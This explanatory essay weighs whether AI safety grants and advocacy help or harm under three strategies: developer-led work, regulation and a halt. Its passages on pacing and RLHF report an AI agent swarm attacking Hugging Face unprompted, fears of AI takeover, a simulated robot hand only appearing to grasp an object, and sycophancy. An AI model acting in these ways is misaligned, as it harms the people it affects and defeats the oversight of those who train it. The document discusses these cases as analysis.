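# Judging whether AI safety funding and advocacy does more good than harm when strategic theories conflict

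## What it means for a portfolio to help or harm

AI safety is the work of keeping very capable AI systems from doing great harm by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The companies that build such systems do some of this work, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest, including research, training for newcomers, policy work and, lately, election campaigns. Donors, advocates and their critics disagree about whether this money does more good than harm, both overall and for individual grants.

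Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, according to the organisation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Epoch publishes benchmarks and data on AI progress, and the grantmakers value it as a public source of truth. Critics of Epoch's earlier funding had objected that AI developers can also use its benchmarks, and that money meant for safety had supported three employees who left in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

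Most people on both sides want very capable AI to arrive without a catastrophe, and they agree on what Epoch published and who left. They disagree about how AI could go well. If governments will write sensible rules once good evidence reaches them, a trusted public measure of AI progress is very valuable. If the only way to avoid a catastrophe is to stop the race to build such AI, a better measure may mostly help the companies that are racing. Some of the dispute has other causes. The founders of Mechanize, for example, do not accept the usual arguments for AI risk. But two people who agree completely about the risk and about what matters can still disagree about the grant.

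A *strategic theory* is a view of how the arrival of very capable AI could go well, and so of which actions help. One such theory, here called the regulation theory, is that governments must add binding rules step by step. Another, the halt theory, is that things go well only if the development of superhuman AI stops until someone can make it safe.

### Who pays

A *portfolio* is all the grants, donations and campaigns of a donor or group of donors, judged together. The largest belongs to Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2025, Forbes India put the foundation at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's own fortune at another $11 billion. By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding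 (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Commitments can run over several years, as Epoch's does, so the 2026 figure is not the amount grantees will spend that year.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for grant seekers and grantmakers, gives figures for the other funders that are often best guesses. Its forecasts for 2026 are about $350 million from donors advised by Longview Philanthropy and about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes the foundation's broader pledge of $1 billion over a year, which also covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of advisers recommends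 grants. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put that year's round at $34.92 million, and the plan for 2026 is $20 million to $40 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, has shrunk to roughly $3 million a year.

Employees of AI companies could outspend all of these. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that its staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity, before a generous company match. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. Political groups are the newest recipients. Anthropic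 gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards. Some advocates also have super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

These funding sources are less independent than they look. Much of the coming money is equity in the companies whose systems the grantees examine. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (TNW, 2026) treats this dependence as the field's main structural weakness. Even Tallinn and Moskovitz probably have substantial financial stakes in AI, Chen (2026) suggests in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. A fall in AI shares would shrink most of the portfolios at once.

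### Value under a theory

Call the portfolio P and the theory T. The value of P under T is then

V(P | T) = expected outcome with P − expected outcome without P,

with both terms worked out as if T were true. An expected outcome is an average over the ways things could turn out, each weighted by its probability. The world without P is the *counterfactual*: what would have happened had the donor not made the grants or run the campaigns. If V is above zero, the portfolio is *net positive* under T. The *sign* of an effect is whether it is good or bad, and it is a separate matter from how large the effect is.

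The same grant can help according to one theory and harm according to another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a grant pays for a public measure of AI progress, like Epoch's, and we judge it by how much it changes the chance that AI goes well. Someone who holds the regulation theory might put that chance at 60% without the grant and 61% with it, because legislators would have evidence to act on. Someone who holds the halt theory might put it at 10% without the grant and 9.5% with it, because developers would have a better target to aim at. The first person would conclude that the grant helps by 1 percentage point, and the second that it harms by 0.5. Each verdict depends only on the difference between the chances with and without the grant, so the second person's much greater pessimism doesn't affect it.

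The phrase "as if T were true" means setting aside a person's doubts about T for now. A donor has to consider those doubts before deciding anything, but including them at this stage would obscure what the two people disagree about. Good advisers already give conditional advice. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025), who had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three rounds, marks the organisations in which he has most confidence and adds the condition that the donor's goals and model of the world match theirs.

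Because V is an expectation, a portfolio can be net positive and still end badly. A grant with a 90% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of +0.8. If the harm occurs, the decision to fund the grant may still have been sound. A bad result from a single grant is therefore usually weak evidence that the donor misjudged the odds.

### Without the money, or with it somewhere else

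"The world without P" is still ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what happens to the money instead. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a set of safety groups and the world ends up at 104 on some scale of goodness (the numbers are again invented). The world would have ended up at 100 if the donor had never spent the money, at 103 if the money had gone to the donor's next choice, say vaccines, and at 106 if a wiser grantmaker had split it differently among safety groups. The portfolio is worth +4, +1 or −2, depending on which of these worlds is the *baseline*, the alternative it is measured against.

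Each baseline suits a different purpose. The first, in which the money is never spent, shows whether the spending made the world better or worse than inaction. It is the least realistic baseline for the largest donors. Tuna and Moskovitz have said that they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, so they would later give any money they held back now. Much of a grant's value then depends on its timing. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. But someone who expects today's grants to speed up dangerous systems would prefer the delay.

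The second baseline, the donor's next choice, suits a donor deciding whether to stay in the field. Coefficient's next choice is fairly clear, since TNW reports that about half of the $2 billion it expects to give across all causes in 2026 goes to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. By this baseline, a safety grant that does a little good may still be a loss if the same money would have bought many malaria nets.

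Almost any portfolio fails when compared with a better way of dividing the money within the field, because someone can nearly always think of one. That makes the comparison a fair standard for grantmakers but a poor way to define harm. Saying that a donor should have funded different safety groups is a much milder criticism than saying that the donor should have kept the money, and people in these disputes easily shift between the two.

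The counterfactual also includes what other donors would do. If a small donor gives $1,000 to a research group that a foundation would otherwise have topped up, the gift mostly frees $1,000 of the foundation's money. This is *displacement*, the replacement of money or work that someone else would have supplied anyway. Displacement varies by recipient and over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* says that large donors have most of the obvious causes covered, but that some partisan organisations and candidates cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small gifts. In 2024 Good Ventures was not planning to fund research on whether digital minds could have moral standing, so another donor's gift there replaced none of its money. By October 2025 it was open to such grants again, so the same gift might replace some of its money.

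### A good portfolio with a harmful next dollar

*Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar, as distinct from the average over all dollars spent. One can be positive while the other is negative. In a hypothetical campaign for AI rules, judged under a theory that such rules help, further spending does less good as the easily persuaded audiences are won over. Meanwhile *backlash*, opposition that would not exist without the campaign, grows with the campaign's size.

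| Total spent | Good done | Cost of backlash | Value of the whole | Value of the last $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| $20 million | 16 | 1 | 15 | +5 |
| $30 million | 19 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| $40 million | 20 | 9 | 11 | −4 |

At $40 million, the campaign has made the world 11 units better than it would have been with no campaign, but its last $10 million made the world 4 units worse. A defender can correctly cite the total gain and a critic the recent loss without either giving the other a reason to change sides.

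The pattern in the table is plausible. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues for more AI safety money in American politics and thinks it could do a great deal of good. But he warns that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to take the money, and that if it flows too narrowly and visibly, it will galvanise opponents and might make the whole issue politically toxic. On his view, the harm comes more from concentrating the money in a few groups than from the total amount, so the same $40 million spread over more kinds of group might avoid the outcome in the last row.

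Returns on safety work can also diminish without any backlash. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, who leads the alignment research group Resolution, thinks alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing marginal returns and should move to government or independent nonprofits. Someone can agree with him and still think those company teams have been worth having.

In the reverse case, which gets less attention, a portfolio is net negative over its life but its next dollar does good. This can happen because the harm from an early mistake stays in the total but has no bearing on what a new grant will achieve. Someone who thinks the $30 million Good Ventures gave OpenAI in 2017 did more harm than all its later grants have done good may still want Good Ventures to make the next grant.

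The effect of additional money usually matters most when deciding what to give now, and at least one funder bases its procedure on estimates of that effect. The sums in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) come from Tallinn and his advisers' estimates of the marginal utility of granting to each organisation.

### Why the parts do not add up

It would be convenient to value each grant alone and add the results. For two grants A and B, though,

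V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B) + interaction,

and the last term can be larger than the others.

Grants can reinforce one another. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring success and the need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, so a programme that trains researchers should make a grant like this one worth more. Suppose such a programme is worth 1 unit alone, a research lab is worth 2 alone, and the two together are worth 6. Removing the programme would lose 4 units (6 − 2), and removing the lab would lose 5 (6 − 1). Two grantmakers who each funded one of these could truthfully claim 4 and 5 units, a total of 9, even though the pair is worth only 6.

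When grants can replace one another, testing them one at a time understates the good they do. Suppose two donors each fully fund the same project, worth 4, and the second grant adds nothing. Removing either grant would change nothing, so an auditor who tests them separately finds that neither did any good, although the project needed at least one of them. Zvi advises donors not to think only on the margin. One reason to take this advice seriously is that several donors can each reason correctly about the next dollar, assuming the others will give, and all hold back, leaving the project with nothing.

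Grants can also undo one another. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and in exchange override many other state laws on AI. One donor might fund a campaign to pass it and another a campaign to stop it. If the campaigns cancel out, the bill's chances of passing don't change, and the good that both donors' money could have done elsewhere is lost.

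The interaction term, like the value of each grant, depends on the strategic theory. If AI goes well because careful companies stay at the frontier and solve the safety problems in time, a programme that trains safety researchers and an AI company that hires them reinforce each other. Under the halt theory, the programme may have supplied staff to a company that should have stopped, and a campaign to stop that company would then partly work against the donor's earlier grant to the programme.

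## Three theories of how AI could go well, and what each says of the others' spending

Few people hold one of these theories in its pure form. The head of an AI company can lobby for laws, and a supporter of a worldwide pause can want careful companies to keep competing in case the pause never comes. But a donor deciding on one more grant has to bet on a particular way the money will lead to a safer outcome, and each theory describes a different way.

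### The developer-led theory

Holders of the developer-led theory believe that somebody will probably build powerful AI whatever any single company does, because several companies and countries are able to. They think a company can still change how carefully people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the version of this theory that led him to co-found Anthropic, where he is chief executive. He thinks the probability that AI proves dangerous depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

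Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its safety methods, and competitors can adopt them. Its practices also attract staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his competitors' behaviour, so it is modest evidence.

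Under this theory, donors can help by funding research. A grant trains a researcher or pays for work on *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. A careful developer hires the researcher or tries the method on its best models, and competitors copy what works. The industry then has better methods by the time it builds systems that could do irreversible harm. Donors who find this plausible fund training programmes, alignment research and outside evaluators. Coefficient Giving's technical grants fit this theory, although it also funds policy work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another, according to Zvi's *AI #189*.

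This theory works only if alignment is moderately hard. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but he would be wrong if no current method could work on systems much smarter than people. Developers also need enough time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives. The careful company has to be near the front, where its example has the most influence, though Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

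Holders of this theory need less help from governments than holders of the others do, and they tend to distrust rival states. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### The regulation theory

Supporters of the regulation theory doubt that competition will spread good practice far enough. They want governments to require risk assessments, audits and incident reports, and to build agencies that can check compliance and tighten the rules as they learn. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in American AI politics, describes the best-funded American example, the Public First network. It consists of Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $40 million, and separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican candidates.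 The network's leaders want binding rules for the leading developers now, with support from both parties.

Under this theory, a grant pays someone to draft a rule, explain the danger to officials, or help elect legislators who would vote for the rule. Once the rule passes, companies that had skipped a cheap safeguard have to adopt it, and inspectors learn what the next rule should cover.

In mid-2026 the head of a European think tank argued that political will is the scarce ingredient in this chain and that more research won't supply it. The author disclosed that the think tank does the kind of advocacy the argument favours, and said this could be seen as either a conflict of interest or two years of data.

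The argument begins with safeguards that companies know about but don't use. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice in the industry would reach 59%. If competition keeps companies from doing even this, governments have to compel them, and whether governments do so depends on the beliefs of perhaps 100 to 1,000 people. The author thinks most of these people have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. About 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed losing control of AI or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Yet American AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. Because a single meeting changes almost nobody's mind, the author also wants funders to stop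 seeing it as wasteful for several groups to deliver the same message.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45% if the world goes on roughly as it is, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement with an enforced slowdown. He previously put the risk under such an agreement at 7%, and he stresses that much depends on how well governments carry it out. These are one researcher's judgements, but they are consistent with the think-tank head's argument.

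A technical reader objected that existing best practices may not be good enough. The author conceded that nobody knows how to align a system far beyond human ability, but replied that audits and incident reports would at least reveal when current methods start to fail. This is a good reason to want transparency rules, but a weaker reason to move money away from research on aligning such systems.

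For the regulation theory to work, laws must take effect before the most dangerous systems arrive, and known safeguards must remove a good part of the risk. Governments must also be competent enough to write and enforce technical rules. But they can regulate domestically first and leave agreements with rival states until later.

### The halt theory

The best-known proponents of the halt theory are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. "It" is a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, built with anything like current methods. In their view, everyone would die even if the developer were careful. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that the book goes well beyond calling the risk worryingly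 high or a slowdown one good strategy among several.

Supporters of halting AI development want a treaty under which states would gather the most powerful AI chips where inspectors can monitor them, ban research that makes AI more capable, and be ready to act against data centres outside the agreement. They compare a large stock of AI chips to a large stock of uranium centrifuges, which no government treats as ordinary business equipment.

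Grants under this theory pay for explaining the danger to the public and to lawmakers until it is normal for politicians to demand a halt. The United States and China would then negotiate a deal, inspectors would verify it, and researchers would use the time to work out how to build such systems safely, if anyone can. MIRI now works mainly on making a halt more likely and helping people understand the situation, though it still sponsors some alignment research. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs legislators directly. Its only staff member in Canada brought together a cross-party group of MPs who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

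The first steps, persuading the public and lawmakers, looked more achievable in 2026 than they had before. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book convinced Representative Greg Casar. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through with urgent questions. In one national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. But that support may not be deep, because voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues even after its importance to them had risen sharply. The later steps, a treaty and its enforcement, remain untested.

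The theory requires that alignment be far too hard for developers to solve during a race, that governments be able to act quickly once their leaders understand this, and that rival states be able to cooperate. The last requirement is very demanding because most governments probably fear a rival with advanced AI more than they fear losing control of AI. As long as they do, they will suspect the motives of whoever proposes the halt.

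The table sets the assumptions side by side.

| | Developer-led theory | Regulation theory | Halt theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Enough to learn from each generation of models | Enough for laws to take effect | Too little unless development stops |
| Difficulty of alignment | Careful developers can solve it | Known safeguards remove much of the risk | Far beyond current methods |
| Governments | Useful but slow | Able to write and enforce technical rules | Able to act fast once leaders understand |
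| Rival states | Hard to trust, so keep the lead | Agreements can follow national rules | Must agree and accept inspection |

### Verdicts on money for research and careful companies

Supporters of a halt think this money helps companies look responsible while they race. Soares complained that one of Amodei's 2026 essays had five large subsections on topics such as AI's benefits and democracies' lead, but only one throwaway line on losing control of AI systems. Amadori, who appears to work with ControlAI, cites the complaint in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* as an example of AI companies hedging to keep both sides happy. At least one reader disputed Soares's description.

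The complaint goes back to at least 2023, when some developers adopted policies that promised stronger safeguards for more capable models. Campaigners for a stop said that developers cited these policies to officials to make a moratorium look extreme. Later, a MIRI employee advised donors not to prioritize training safety researchers, because most newcomers wanted jobs at the largest developers. The employee, who described this view as personal and pessimistic, also thought that Redwood and METR, which evaluates AI models, did good work but didn't need the money.

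Some critics outside both organisations reach a similar verdict. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who says he has only medium confidence in his views, thinks the plan to keep good companies ahead amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan to win the race, because the good side accelerates in both. Amodei rejects this description and says the "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Zvi answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running both races at once and draws competitors into both, which he argues is a bad trade if its standard of safety is far too low.

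Events in September 2026 pose a difficulty for the claim that safety work makes a race respectable. If safety work mainly reassured people, warnings from inside the companies should have calmed the public, but they seem to have alarmed it. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views. A supporter of the halt theory can reply that he had to leave to have that effect. Whether safety research also speeds deployment by making AI systems easier to sell is a separate question.

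Supporters of regulation object that donors who rely on careful companies are complacent. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, once thought that avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI would require some very deep insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or will to carry out. He seems to have meant systems near human level rather than superintelligence. His pessimism lends the objection some weight because he is a technical researcher. If he is right, grants for new measures will do little until someone makes companies adopt the existing ones.

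### Verdicts on money for rules

Amodei supports binding rules but worries that they will come too late. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In September, he proposed that companies set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, since passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would let the government block the release, and even the internal use, of a dangerous model, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions.

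A donor who holds the developer-led theory can count a grant for regulation as progress if the rules leave careful companies able to compete. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is an example. The gift also makes a campaign for binding rules depend heavily on money from a company that those rules would regulate.

Halt supporters object that advocates of regulation soften their message so much that the warning is lost. In October 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review he leads. Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner for a stop, replied that it was disheartening to find superintelligence and loss of control missing. The think-tank head who wants more advocacy reports a similar case, in which around ten civil society groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a call for red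 lines on AI, but they named no specific risk in the submission because they feared officials would dismiss the whole letter. The think tank declined to sign and sent its own.

Some supporters of a halt therefore want every proposal for regulation to admit that a halt would be better. Otherwise, they think, people who influence policy will never learn how many of those working on the problem would prefer one. Advocates of regulation reasonably answer that an official who would reject a halt might still approve an audit. A grant that pays for the audit then does good under the theory that favors regulation, but may do harm under the theory that favors a halt, because the official may be satisfied with the audit.

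### Verdicts on money for a halt

Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of great benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people can't build AI safely.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and would like a worldwide pause, makes a more detailed case against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he defines it, its supporters tell careful companies to stop and their worried employees to quit, whether or not anyone else stops. Zvi summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before attacking it. In his summary, Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so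 in many of the worlds where humanity survives, careful companies manage the race well, and a campaign that empties those companies of careful people damages that fallback.

A little algebra shows what the dispute depends on. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance that things go well with one, and c the chance that they go well without one. Suppose a campaign raises p by x and lowers c by y. The overall chance of a good outcome then changes by

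x(a − c) − (1 − p − x)y.

In an invented example, p is 10%, a is 80%, and the campaign raises the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points but lowers the fallback's chance of going well by 3. If the fallback started with a 50% chance of going well, the campaign lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by about 1 point, but if it started with a 10% chance, the campaign raises the overall chance by about 1 point. Whether the campaign helps or harms therefore depends on how likely careful companies are to succeed without a pause.

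Critics of Alexander also dispute y, the damage to the fallback. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that a company would begin alone and end if nobody followed. The company would move its staff to alignment and product work in the meantime, so most of the careful people would still be there afterwards. Irving also thinks Alexander is wrong about the game theory, because getting a company to agree to a conditional pause isn't strictly easier than getting it to agree simply to pause. A conditional promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies tend not to do. Zvi thinks people who resign and raise the alarm have obviously had an effect.

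The two sides may be closer than the argument suggests. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies most committed to alignment. The two sides still disagree about what those companies should do if both options fail.

Supporters of gradual regulation worry that a halt would be overreach. Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, thinks that a bias towards action would lock in bad rules, and that the US government is too incompetent and self-serving to hold sweeping powers over the technology. He favours light regulation and is at the cautious end of this theory. The think-tank head replies that they mainly disagree about the probability of catastrophe, and that if the risk of a takeover is close to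 50%, doing nothing would cause much more harm than a bad law.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, warns that raising awareness without a concrete proposal can make matters worse, because alarmed people start racing or found new companies, as OpenAI's founders did. This warning applies less to a treaty campaign, which has a concrete proposal, than to general alarm about AI. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) raised an older objection, that progress could be very fast after a pause, leaving researchers less time to find and correct mistakes. But a government strong enough to decide when work resumes could presumably also decide how fast it goes.

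### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026 the best-known proponents of the developer-led theory changed what they were asking for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If the trend went far enough, a system could design its own successor, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Manton (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, but doubted that he could take it seriously from a company that would keep earning billions of dollars while its competitors stood still.

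In late July, employees of several leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day later, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

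The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, a narrower request than some headlines suggested. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* finds three claims implicit in the statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously dangerous, and an option to slow it is a good response. A supporter of a halt could accept all three and still think the statement far too weak.

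In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

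His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

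Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His change of position is consistent with the developer-led theory, because he still expects careful developers to solve the problem by studying their models, but now thinks they need more time.

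The change made it easier for donors to defend grants for verification methods, which can meet three needs. A company that slows down needs to know whether its competitors have slowed too, a regulator needs to know whether companies obey the rules, and the parties to a treaty need to catch anyone who cheats. A supporter of a halt might still object if companies used the methods mainly to make continued development look safe.

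### What still separates pacing from a halt

Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. By the end of November he had suggested a law under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would begin by waiting 14 days, as an experiment.

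Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much these periods would delay AI progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. In the model, the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are median estimates with very wide uncertainty, but the delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said would help.

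Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the United States could not do it alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about an international deal, and then try very hard to reach one. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as competition allowed. This is close to the halt theory, though some advocates of a halt would not support his plan because of his willingness to resume.

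Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, leaves less room for compromise. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After seeing the 14-day promise, he changed the 50 to 85. He allows, optimistically, for six more generations of Anthropic's models before self-improvement becomes critical, which at 14 days each comes to twelve weeks.

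The comparison is fair if nobody can learn where the edge is without driving over it. Amodei's case rests on the belief that developers can, because current models show mild forms of the problems later ones could have. He and Häggström would agree if either changed his mind on this point.

### Where they disagree about the facts

These judgments depend most on how hard alignment is. If another year or two of work on current models would greatly reduce the risk, the developer-led theory with pacing looks good, and so does much of the money spent on alignment research. If the problem needs many years, or insights that nobody has, a company's care mostly won't prevent disaster. Work on current models gives some evidence either way, but one side would take good results to show that the methods work, and the other that they work only on systems too weak to defeat them.

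People also disagree about how much time is left, and estimates changed a lot in late 2026. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for an explosive acceleration after METR reported on how far AI was speeding up AI research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi thinks many people have revised their estimates too far, and that the world could still look mostly normal in 2029. A very short timeline is worst for plans that depend on ordinary legislation. It also makes a treaty harder to reach, since nobody has begun to negotiate one, and leaves companies little time to learn from their own models.

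The evidence is mixed on whether companies adopt good practices without being forced to. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that soon after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, his rival Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This is a very clear example of the "Race to the Top". SaferAI's low scores are evidence against it, and a company gives up less by promising to admit evaluators than by promising to hold back a profitable model.

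It is harder to test whether governments would act if their leaders understood the danger, because few leaders have said what they believe. It is even less clear that states could cooperate. Alberto reports that Donald Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. People who think large agreements grow out of small ones will see this as a start, but those who think the two governments mainly want to win will expect them to agree on nothing more.

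## Whether safety research brings dangerous systems closer

People who object that safety research speeds up the race to dangerous AI can mean several things. The research may make models more capable or easier to sell. It may fix visible faults that would have delayed a release. It may save a company money it would otherwise have spent on the same work. Or it may prevent small failures that would have alarmed governments. A project can avoid one of these effects and still have another.

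### Research that makes models more useful

The standard example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed the method to make an AI system do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It also helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

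*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that RLHF advances AI and hides misalignment. Hiding misalignment would matter even to someone who doesn't mind faster progress. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* explains why RLHF might do this. Engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. RLHF rewards whatever human judges approve of, so it corrects the faults they notice and favours the ones they systematically miss. The remaining faults are harder to see, which makes a catastrophic error more likely to arrive without warning. This can happen even with a weak model that isn't scheming, because the training itself selects for what people overlook.

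*Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an early case from Christiano's work in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping an object. It also lists sycophancy, or insincere agreement with the user, which larger models trained with RLHF seem to show.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, restates the defence in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025). In Dai's version, the hard problem is aligning systems as they become far more capable, researchers first need to learn how to align current models, and work on RLHF builds the necessary knowledge and skills.

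A defender can add that companies selling assistants had every reason to develop something like RLHF on their own. But if so, the researchers did less good as well as less harm. If companies would have had the method a year later, the researchers brought better products forward by a year and gained an extra year to work on the harder problem. Whether they did more good than harm then depends on what they learned in that year, which is very hard to measure.

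Worrying about this mechanism can also hold back alignment research. One reader of Dai's post complained that the fear of advancing AI "terrifies people out of thinking about AI alignment in novel concrete ways", and thought it had done more to hold back neglected ideas than to slow AI. Another reader believed the opposite, but conceded that the claim would be hard to study without bias.

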